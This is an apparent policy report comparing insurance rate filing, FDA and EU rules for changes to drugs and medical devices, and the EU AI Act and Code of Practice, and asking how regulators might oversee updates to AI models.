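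A more recent Canadian study points the other way. *The Price of Over-Regulation* (Caracciolo 2025), published by the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, found that insurers in stricter provinces respond less to rising claims. But the provinces it classes as file-and-use are British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan, where public insurers dominate, so ownership could explain some of the difference. Caracciolo also uses the label "modified file-and-use" for the private-market provinces that Kelly and colleagues code as prior approval.

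The US industry's figures on competition are just as hard to interpret. In car insurance, regulators increasingly granted less than insurers requested, and the market became about 9% more concentrated between 2010 and 2023. In home insurance, the Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance* shows a similar trend in regulators' decisions between 2018 and 2024, but concentration fell by 14.6%. If tougher review reliably drove out competitors, both markets should have become more concentrated.

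### What carries over to AI

These studies measure prices, availability and insurers' exits, but not accidents or misuse. A legislature therefore cannot use them to estimate how many harmful AI updates a reviewer would catch, or to judge whether catching them would justify the delay. The result on spillovers does not transfer directly either, because it depends on an insurer needing to rebuild its capital after paying large claims, and a developer whose update is stuck in review is not in that position.

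The findings about regulators are more useful. If a law gave an AI regulator thirty days to object, how long developers actually waited would also depend on the size of the staff, when a filing counts as complete, and how willing officials are to let the period run out. Anyone comparing AI regimes should therefore record actual review times and refusals from the start.

The Canadian evidence is also a reason to consider the wait for approval separately from the standard a change must meet. If insurers withdraw mainly because regulators hold prices too low, a short wait need not drive AI developers away, but a standard they cannot meet profitably might.

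Companies also plan around slow regulators. Milliman advises insurers that want to launch quickly to file first in states with short approval times, see how the product performs, and correct it before filing in stricter states. Customers in the faster states therefore test the product for customers elsewhere. AI developers would have the same incentive if some jurisdictions required approval and others only a filing. The strict jurisdictions would then be safer partly because users elsewhere had already found faults in the models.

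## Which changes to an approved drug need permission first?

Drug regulators sort changes mainly by how much harm each could do. They can't sort them by size, as insurance regulators often can with price rises, because changes to a drug have no common unit like a percentage.

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company submits an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its clinical trials and a detailed description of how it makes the drug. After approval, it must tell FDA about every change to the approved conditions, except variations the application already allows. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts manufacturing changes by their potential to harm the drug's "identity, strength, quality, purity, or potency", where these affect safety or effectiveness. Roughly, these terms mean that each tablet should contain the right substance in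 the right amount, have no harmful impurities, and work as well as before.

### The US tiers

A change is major if it has a "substantial potential" for such harm. An example is a new method of sterilising an injectable drug. The company must file a supplement, which is a request to change the approved application, describing the change and including its test data. It can't distribute the altered product until FDA approves the supplement. There is no deemer period, so the company has to wait however long FDA takes, although it can ask for a faster review if delay would harm public health or cause it extraordinary hardship.

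A change with moderate potential for harm also needs a supplement, but the company may start distributing 30 days after FDA receives it. A maker of a protein drug can use this route to install equipment of a different design, if the process stays the same. FDA can delay distribution by telling the company within those 30 days that the change is really a major one or that information is missing. If FDA doesn't reply, the company may go ahead, but it doesn't yet have approval, unlike an insurer whose deemer period has run out. FDA continues its review, and if it disapproves a manufacturing change, it can order the company to stop distributing the product.

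A company can make some moderate changes as soon as FDA receives the supplement, such as adding a test that gives more assurance of a drug's purity.

Companies report minor changes, which have "minimal potential" for harm, in their next annual report. For instance, a company can remove an ingredient that only colours a tablet and tell FDA up to a year later. It must still assess the effects of the change before distributing the product. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) added this requirement to the regulation. The annual report must give the date of each change and the test data.

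The company initially decides which tier a change belongs in. FDA can correct a wrong choice before distribution if the company files with a 30-day wait, but not if the company reports a risky change only in its annual report.

### How long the reviews take

Drug companies pay fees towards FDA's reviews, and FDA commits to targets in return. *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets a target of four months for deciding on 90% of manufacturing supplements that need prior approval, and six months for 90% of the others. The longer target for less risky changes makes sense because the company can usually sell the altered product before FDA decides, so a moderate change may be in use for five months by then. Supplements about a drug's effectiveness, such as a request to add a new use, have a target of ten months, or six if FDA gives them priority.

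FDA mostly meets these targets. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, it acted on time on 97% of the 1,411 prior approval manufacturing supplements it received in fiscal year 2024, and on 98% of the 1,796 other manufacturing supplements. A refusal counts as acting on time, and major new information from the company can extend the deadline by two months. Still, FDA's record is better than that of the insurance departments whose reviews run far past the statutory period. Fees that pay for reviewers may be part of the reason.

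The same figures show that much of a regulator's work can come from changes. FDA received 129 original applications under the programme that year, and about 25 manufacturing supplements for each one. Prior approval supplements then rose to 1,667 in fiscal 2025, a third above the average of the previous five years. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA's proposal for 2028 to 2032 still keeps the same targets.

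### Why a stronger warning can go out first

Changes to a drug's label normally need approval first. However, as soon as FDA receives the supplement, a company with new information may add or strengthen a warning or an instruction that makes dosing safer, or delete a false or unsupported claim about what the drug does.

Suppose that reports after approval link a painkiller to liver damage in heavy drinkers. The company can add a warning without waiting for FDA, because doctors would otherwise keep prescribing the drug to those people without knowing of the danger. If FDA later finds the evidence too weak, some patients will have gone without a useful painkiller for a while, but that is usually the smaller harm. The company would need approval to delete the warning, even though this changes the same words on the label, because a mistake could injure people. The rule therefore depends on whether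 a change makes the label more or less cautious, as well as on the size of the change.

Extra warnings can also frighten patients away from a drug they need and make the important warnings harder to find. A company can therefore use the fast route only if the evidence that the drug causes the harm described in the warning meets a set standard. Companies also can't use this route to change the summary of highlights at the top of a prescription label, though they can make a few trivial edits and list them in the annual report. This is a little odd, since a busy doctor presumably reads the summary first.

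Direction matters in manufacturing as well. A company can add a quality test at once, but it must wait 30 days to drop one, even to match an official published standard. If no such exception applies, changing the approved specifications requires prior approval. (Whether direction could also sort AI updates is a question for "What should a materiality threshold measure?")

### Agreeing on changes in advance

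A company that sells a drug in a hundred countries may have to clear the same change with dozens of regulators. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, wrote that worldwide approval of even a simple manufacturing change could take more than five years, and that companies might abandon improvements if the burden outweighed the benefit. This is an industry view, but prior approval can indeed lead a factory to keep using an older process because getting a better one approved isn't worth the effort.

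The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical standards, tried to reduce this burden with a guideline called Q12, which FDA adopted in 2021. One of its tools is the established condition, a part of the approved application that is necessary to assure the product's quality. A company has to make a submission to change an established condition (Eglovitch 2021, *ICH Q12*), but it can manage the other details itself.

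For example, an application might state that a machine mixes a powder for 15 minutes at a certain speed. If the company shows by experiment that speed makes no difference within a wide range, but uneven mixing gives some tablets too much of the drug, it can propose evenness as the established condition and leave speed out. It could then change the speed without a filing. Companies can propose such conditions for one step of the process or for the whole manufacturing section, but FDA doesn't require them to. Citeline's *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight* reports that Sandoz cut the number of established conditions in one application by 19%. Most companies that used the guideline in their applications got lighter oversight of later changes, though some had difficulties.

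The other main tool is a change protocol. The company describes a type of change it expects to make, the tests it will run and the results that would count as a pass. FDA reviews the protocol as a major change. If FDA approves the protocol, it may let the company report later changes of that type in a lighter tier, because the agreed tests have lowered the risk. For example, a company planning a second factory could agree with FDA in advance which measurements of the new factory's first batches must match those from the old one. Medical devices have a similar tool, the predetermined change control plan (see "How can medical device software change without a new application?").

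ICH Q12 was meant to align countries' rules, but countries have adopted it at different speeds. When FDA adopted it, companies could use change protocols in both the US and the EU, but established conditions only in the US, according to *US Implementation of ICH Q12*. Health Canada planned to start in December 2025 with some change protocols but no established conditions.

### The EU's types of variation

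The EU calls changes to an authorised medicine "variations". *European Medicines Agency post-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026) gives each type except the most significant a plain nickname.

Under Type IA ("do and tell"), the company makes a change with minimal or no impact, such as a new company address, and reports it in an annual update within 12 months, or immediately if the guidelines list it as needing prompt notice. Under Type IB ("tell, wait and do"), the company notifies the agency and waits 30 days from when the agency accepts the notification as valid. Type II changes, which may significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy, need approval. The standard review lasts 60 days, with 30 for urgent safety issues and 90 for new uses. If the reviewers have questions, they stop the clock, by default for a month, and then take another 30 to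 60 days to assess the answers, so a 60-day review can last five months.

| Kind of change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Major manufacturing change | Wait for approval; target of 4 months | Type II: wait for approval; 60 days plus pauses |
| New use for the drug | Wait for approval; target of 10 months, or 6 with priority | Type II: wait for approval; 90 days plus pauses |
| Moderate change | File, then wait 30 days | Type IB: notify, then wait 30 days |
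| Urgent safety information | Strengthen the warning once FDA has the filing | Urgent safety restriction: apply within 15 days of starting it |
| Minor change | Annual report | Type IA: annual update or immediate notice |

A change that fits none of the EU's listed categories counts as Type IB by default, unless it is large enough to need an extension of the authorisation. The agency then checks whether the change could have a significant impact, and if so asks the company to apply again under Type II. AI regulators would need a similar default, because developers will invent kinds of update that their list doesn't cover.

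The EU has loosened its categories. According to EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*, a revised regulation took effect on 1 January 2025, and new guidelines have applied since 15 January 2026. Workload was part of the reason, since EMA's *New variations guidelines to streamline lifecycle management of medicines* mentions a growing number of submissions. The guidelines also add categories for a lifecycle document, which in ICH Q12 lists a product's established conditions and how the company must report changes to them.

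After years of experience, regulators dropped a numerical threshold for chemical active substances, according to slides from EMA's *New Variations Guidelines webinar for MAH (human)* (2026). Under that threshold, which the slides call "arbitrary", a company needed a heavier filing if it made batches more than ten times larger than the originally approved size. Companies must now review how they control impurities instead, and supply data from two batches rather than one. The old threshold did catch cumulative drift, because it measured growth from the original approval. But regulators decided that batch size was a poor proxy for the risk to patients, and an AI rule that counted changed weights or extra training time could have the same weakness.

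### Keeping a drug the same and improving a model

The lighter routes for manufacturing changes work because drug makers usually want the product to stay the same. A company that moves production to a new factory can test batches from both factories in a laboratory. If they match, the original clinical trials still apply, because patients are taking effectively the same drug.

AI developers usually update a model to make it behave differently. A test that required the new version to perform the same as the old one would have rejected DeepSeek's V3-0324 for its much higher mathematics score. The more a model's behaviour changes, the less a regulator can learn about the new version from a safety evaluation of the old one.

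Drug law has routes for changes that make a product do something new, but they are slow. The US target for reviewing a new use is ten months. If a drug's application relies partly on other companies' studies, the maker must submit a new application, rather than a supplement, to add a different active ingredient. Lawmakers who copied these tiers literally would probably put most retrained models on the slow routes. DeepSeek served five more versions under the name deepseek-chat between the release of V2-0517 in May 2024 and the end of March 2025, a little over ten months.

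Some AI updates resemble moving a drug's production to a new factory. A developer that quantises a model wants it to cost less to run while giving much the same answers, and can check this by comparing both versions' answers to the same questions. But it has to know which differences matter. Drug makers and regulators have long experience of how impurities or a wrong dose affect patients, whereas there is no agreed short list of measurements that would show a chatbot is as safe as before.

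Biological medicines, which are made in living cells, are a closer comparison. Their molecules are large and hard to describe completely, and until January 2026 the EU treated many manufacturing changes for them as major (Type II) by default. It now reserves that category for manufacturing changes that could have a significant impact, as it does for chemical drugs. An AI regulator could also start with a cautious default and relax it as evidence accumulates, though many harmless updates would have to wait for approval at first.

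The US test for manufacturing changes concerns only adverse effects, so a company can make its drug purer without failing it. An AI rule could do the same by listing safety properties that no update may worsen and leaving developers free to improve everything else. It would still need tests that can detect harm to those properties when the rest of the model's behaviour also changes (see "Can tests show that an update stayed within its limits?").

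Established conditions could help with the problem of trivial updates. A developer and a regulator might agree that changes to a safety classifier's settings or to the system prompt's instructions about self-harm need a filing, while changes to the wording of a greeting do not. But the developer would have to show which parts matter, and this could be harder than it is for a drug maker, who can vary the mixing speed and measure the tablets. An instruction about tone may affect how a chatbot answers a question about overdoses, and the developer might not think to check.

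The duty to assess every manufacturing change before distribution would be easier to adopt. A developer that updates its chatbot every Monday could test each package, record the date and results, and report them once a year without delaying a release. The regulator would learn of a bad update late, but it would have the developer's test results from before the release.

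## How can medical device software change without a new application?

Many medical devices contain AI models, and their makers want to retrain those models as new patient data come in. A company normally needs FDA clearance before making a significant change. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a plan of future changes, which the company can then make without applying again. These plans are probably the nearest precedent for regulating AI updates, but they rely on a clear statement of what the product is for.

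### The ordinary rule for software changes

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the predicate). The company needs a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to the device's intended use (the medical purpose it is sold for) or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

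The device test counts improvements as well as harms, unlike the test for drug manufacturing, so a device maker must seek approval before releasing an update that significantly improves clinical results. Since most AI updates aim to improve something, the device test would require prior approval for far more of them than the drug test would.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks the test into questions that the company answers itself. The questions are paraphrased here with FDA's hypothetical examples.

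| Question about the change | If yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? | Keep a record | A patch for a security hole |
| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Keep a record | A fix for software that cut barcodes short |
| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? | New 510(k) | A new measurement on a brain monitor, which could mislead a doctor if it is wrong |
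| Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent significant harm? | New 510(k) | Two specific blockage alarms on an infusion pump in place of one general alarm |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | A revised algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms |

If none of these questions settles whether the change needs a new application, the company considers a few other factors, such as whether it has completely rewritten a core algorithm. If those factors don't call for an application either, it documents its reasoning and makes the change. Significant harm means an injury that needs professional treatment, permanent impairment or death. Software faults are systematic, so companies often can't estimate how likely one is to hurt somebody. In that case FDA advises them to judge the risk by severity alone.

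Two of the examples involve a surgical robot that halts when its position sensors disagree by too much. False halts distract the surgeon, and in both examples the maker updates the software to reduce them. In one, the maker widens the permitted movement at the tip of the instrument. This changes a safety limit that FDA has cleared, so the maker needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the wider limit safe. In the other, the maker improves the calculation and keeps the movement within the old limit, so it doesn't need a new 510(k).

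A drug company with new evidence can strengthen a label warning as soon as FDA receives the filing, whereas the infusion pump maker must wait for clearance to make its alarm more informative. This difference makes some sense because new alarm software can malfunction, unlike a new sentence on a label. However, a device company can usually add a redundant safeguard without a 510(k) if the cleared device already controls the risk.

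The company has to go through the questions again if routine tests of a supposedly minor change produce unexpected results. If it has concluded that a change could significantly affect safety, it must submit a 510(k) even when every test goes well.

To catch cumulative drift, FDA also requires the company to compare each new version with the one in its most recent 510(k), rather than with the previous release. Suppose each of five updates makes a monitor a fifth of a second slower to show a reading. Each delay looks unimportant on its own, but at the fifth update the company must assess the full one-second delay compared with the version FDA cleared. Flex-rating laws in insurance have no equivalent, because they cover only the previous twelve months.

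A company doesn't notify FDA of changes that fall below the threshold. It only keeps records and shows them to an investigator on request, as under the "no file" rule in insurance. If a company misjudges a change, FDA may not find out until it inspects the company or a patient is hurt.

The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The threshold for changes is also lower. A change generally needs a supplement if it has any effect on safety or effectiveness, significant or not. One common type is the 180-day supplement. For a minor change to design or software, the company can request a "real-time" review, in which FDA and the company go through the supplement together in a meeting or similar forum. The company includes smaller changes in periodic reports.

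### Plans for changes that have not happened yet

Retraining a diagnostic model usually changes its clinical performance, so under the ordinary rule a company that retrained every month could need twelve 510(k) submissions a year. FDA suggested an alternative in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a legal basis in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4). Under that section, a company needs no new submission for a change consistent with a predetermined change control plan that FDA has authorised.

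The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, which presumably stops a company from selling a defective product on the promise of repairing it later. A device cleared through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

Under another clause, a company that wants to show its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version FDA reviewed, not a version that has since changed under the plan. Otherwise, changes that FDA had never examined individually could become the baseline for a competitor's device, whose own later changes could become the baseline for the next.

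The statute covers every type of device, and FDA issued a general draft guidance on change control plans in August 2024. For AI, FDA has gone further by finalizing its 2023 draft guidance as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. The final version changed little of substance. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that it extended the scope from machine learning to AI in general, and RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that it added a section on tracking versions of the device and its plan. The August 2025 version keeps the same basic scheme, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

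A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change the company intends to make and the performance it expects. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Typical changes are retraining on new data of the same kind or making the software work with another manufacturer's scanner. The company also states how often it expects to update, whether the changes will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

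The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The company sets the pass mark in advance and tests each new version against both the original device and the previous version. If a version fails, the company must record the failure and hold the change back. It may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable when a file was corrupt, but it gives a company under commercial pressure an incentive to look for such causes.

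The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. A table then links each planned change to its test methods, so a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. FDA also generally expects them to stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. This is because FDA would struggle to judge in advance whether the device was safe for different patients. It makes some exceptions, such as for naming another device that the product can work with. Some changes may be unsuitable for a plan, whatever the device.

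FDA is willing to consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests that companies limit how far these updates can go. By contrast, the AI devices on sale in December 2024 were "locked", according to Healthcare Dive, meaning that their algorithms could not change over time.

### An intensive care alarm with a plan

One of FDA's hypothetical devices is software that monitors intensive care patients' heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen readings, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The software gives too many false alarms. Its plan lets the company update the model by retraining it on more data, provided that the false alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's sensitivity.

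FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. The company tests both models on 1,000 recorded emergencies. The original detects 900 and the updated model detects 890, and their results differ on 70. The estimated loss is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. Even a loss of 2.6 points is within the margin, so the company can release the update if false alarms have fallen enough.

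With only 200 emergencies and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.7. The estimated loss would still be one point, but the update would fail because the interval includes losses larger than 3 points. Having little test data therefore doesn't make it easier for a company to pass. The margin is also measured from the original device, so a series of retrainings can't each lose another 3 points and still pass.

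After a successful update, the company revises the labelling to show the new performance and informs the hospitals. FDA recommends that the labelling disclose the plan from the start and warn users that updates may change how the device performs. It also recommends describing the changes made so far, the data behind them and the current performance, and telling users about each change, for example through a version history. If a device has a unique identifier, a new version needs a new identifier. Users of such a device would know more about what they are using than users of the consumer chatbots that Abraham and Bucknall examined.

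### Changes outside the plan

In a second scenario, retraining does not change the alarm's sensitivity or false alarm rate, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to add this claim to the indications for use, which requires a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the company doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In another of FDA's examples, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for a particular group of patients. The company retrains the model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the agreed measure of the right answer) from the one in its protocol, so the change needs a new submission. This strictness is justified, because a company that could choose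 its measure after seeing the results could make almost any update pass.

If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". Selling it is then illegal, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. When the company next applies for something outside the plan, it has to summarise the changes it has already made under the plan, but FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those changes were adequate.

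In insurance terms, a plan combines prior approval of a type of change with "no file" for each change of that type. The company documents an update in its own quality system and doesn't have to send FDA the results before release. FDA may require notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. It also suggests that companies consider criteria for a rollback, but only in one question in a long appendix.

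Outsiders depend on a device's public summary. FDA recommends, but does not require, that it cover the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Companies can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company with a 510(k) can also omit the summary if it promises to supply safety information to anyone who asks. So a doctor may learn that an alarm's software can change but have trouble finding out how much sensitivity it is allowed to lose.

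Other countries are also interested in predetermined change control plans. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's account of a conference, calls their global adoption "burgeoning". In 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how agencies may adopt them, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports. The document covers only software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, and each regulator still has to write its own rules. The EU AI Act has a comparable exemption for planned changes (see "What do AI laws require when a model changes?").

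### Devices built on generative AI

FDA was still working out its approach to generative AI in autumn 2026. It had published a discussion paper and was seeking comments on what RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls a "competency-based" approach. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. In October, British and American officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston, as RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports. (MHRA is the UK's medicines and devices regulator.)

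The paper proposes assessing risk on two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, supports the idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber describes a range from tools that give patients information to systems that can initiate clinical orders.

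The axes that rank devices could also help sort updates. If a company adds a tool that lets its software order a blood test as well as suggest one, the device has moved along the first axis, even if the weights are the same and every answer is as accurate as before. A regulator could treat such a move as a reason for a new review.

### What is a chatbot's intended use?

FDA can regulate software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and some software of this kind is excluded. A chatbot sold for general conversation probably isn't a device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. An update could therefore make the chatbot much better at reading X-rays without making it a device, though advertising it for that purpose might. The Chamber wants FDA to keep defining devices by intended use.

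A device's intended use also limits what a plan can allow, and this limit is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The maker of the intensive care alarm can state its purpose in a sentence. A chatbot's developer could write "answers questions and helps with tasks", but then almost no update would fall outside the plan. If the developer listed particular uses instead, customers would soon use the chatbot for others.

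General models are also harder to test. Hospital records show which patients became unstable, so the alarm's maker can count how many emergencies each version caught. There is no such record for most of what people ask a chatbot, and often no agreed right answer. FDA also expects companies to check that a change hasn't damaged functions it wasn't meant to affect. The maker of a device with a handful of functions can do this, but a developer can't list everything a general model does, let alone test it all after each update.

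A rule based on the developer's claims would also miss much of the change in how people use a chatbot, because users discover unplanned abilities by trying things and tell others what works. The alarm's maker, by contrast, had to apply before advertising its model's new ability to predict, and hospitals had little reason to rely on that ability until then.

The plan fits some parts of a chatbot much better than the whole. A safety classifier, for instance, is a kind of alarm. A developer could agree with a regulator that it may retrain the classifier every week to block fewer harmless questions about medicines, provided that the share of dangerous overdose questions it catches stays within one percentage point of the last reviewed version's. The faulty Monday package described earlier would have failed that test, but only if the test set contained the sort of overdose question that the new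 classifier let through. People also keep finding new ways to phrase such questions, so the test set would need regular additions. (For experiments on whether tests can keep updates within limits, see "Can tests show that an update stayed within its limits?")

The maker of a medical device built on another company's general-purpose model also doesn't control all the updates. If the device requests the model by a general name rather than a specific version, it can change overnight without anyone following the protocol. In its 2017 guidance, FDA already expects companies to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain. For a language model, this would mean using a snapshot and planning how to test its successor before the provider retires the snapshot. A snapshot doesn't fix the system prompt or the classifiers, so the device maker would still have to detect changes to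 those from the model's answers.

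## What do AI laws require when a model changes?

As of December 2026, a company can update a general-purpose model in the EU, California or New York without waiting for government approval. China makes companies wait before launching a public chatbot, but its published rules require less for later changes. (For the US federal testing framework, see "Should governments approve AI models before release?") As in insurance, the labels "prior approval" and "file-and-use" matter less than when a company must submit something and whether anyone can stop the change.

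### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest update rule to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

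Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The word "affected" in the definition leaves it unclear whether an improvement counts. FDA settles that question clearly for both devices and drug manufacturing, but in opposite ways. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

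Planned changes do not require a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act states this for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The exemption resembles the predetermined change control plan for medical devices, but FDA has to authorise a device maker's plan. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk AI systems carry out their own conformity assessments, and so judge their own plans. A provider that interpreted its plan broadly could avoid reassessment for years, and the authorities might not notice unless they asked for the documents.

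For these self-assessed systems, the rule is close to "no file" in insurance, except that the provider must assess the change before using it. Some biometric systems and many products instead need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a government. If a change could affect compliance, the provider must tell that body, which decides whether the system needs a new assessment. This is prior approval, though usually by a private organisation.

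*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case that would be hard to classify. A hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation for each result. The hospital's engineers make further changes through an API. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

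If a hospital's engineers retrain a model and add new explanations, the changes could be a substantial modification under the EU AI Act even if the model's accuracy stays the same. The retraining could be exempt if the original provider had planned for it, but the new explanations probably weren't planned, and they could affect compliance with the transparency requirements. If the changes did amount to a substantial modification, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider, with a provider's duties.

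Ferrario's own test is whether the system keeps the same function, the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the same level of trustworthiness. The test would push providers to state their commitments precisely enough for an auditor to check. But it is too strict to use literally as a trigger for fresh review, because an update that made the triage system more trustworthy would fail it.

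The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess conformity.

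Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification. A company that sells a triage system in early 2027 can therefore stay exempt by leaving the design alone. That incentive to avoid changes is awkward for software that may need retraining whenever the patient population changes.

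### Is an updated general-purpose model still the same model?

Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a changed model counts as a new one. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, in which it learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. It legally remains the same model whatever the original provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. By this test, V4-Flash remained the same model after DeepSeek retrained it in July 2026, and would have done so even if DeepSeek had renamed it.

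Throughout a model's life, its provider must keep the documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If an updated model still counts as the same model under the broad definition, a company can apparently keep updating such a model until then without meeting the new duties.

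A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP.

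The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would cover a modification to a large model but not the same modification to a small one.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example above, that is a thirtieth of the true threshold. A developer that keeps its training computation secret may therefore make the rule much stricter for companies that build on its model.

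A modifier that crosses the line has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier also takes on the duties to assess and reduce that risk, and must notify the Commission. The Commission itself expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. (On whether computation is a good measure of change, see "What should a materiality threshold measure?")

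### When must a developer update its safety report?

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risks, requires a signatory to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time it releases a model. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The chapter specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

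The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the report's justification. Examples include further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, access to new tools, and a larger inference budget. The Code therefore covers some of the changes outside the model's weights that Abraham and Bucknall found governance frameworks tend to miss. The report must also include the system prompt, although correcting a typo in it wouldn't trigger an update.

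If a deliberate change to a model on the market triggers an updated report, the company must finish that report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office the report within five business days of its own internal sign-off. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay.

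This filing rule is use-and-file, but the company must do the analysis first, unlike an Illinois car insurer. The assessment can also take longer than many regulators' waiting periods. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, so a company that made a material change every week could not evaluate each one from scratch. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still hold. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points it sets, such as a certain amount of further training.

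For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

A model has that status for a particular risk if it passes three tests against a reference model:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
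- The model scores no higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

A model that passes doesn't need testing by outside evaluators, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, which should limit cumulative drift, much as FDA's comparison rule for devices does. But a model already on the market when the Code was published can also serve as a reference, even if no one assessed it that thoroughly.

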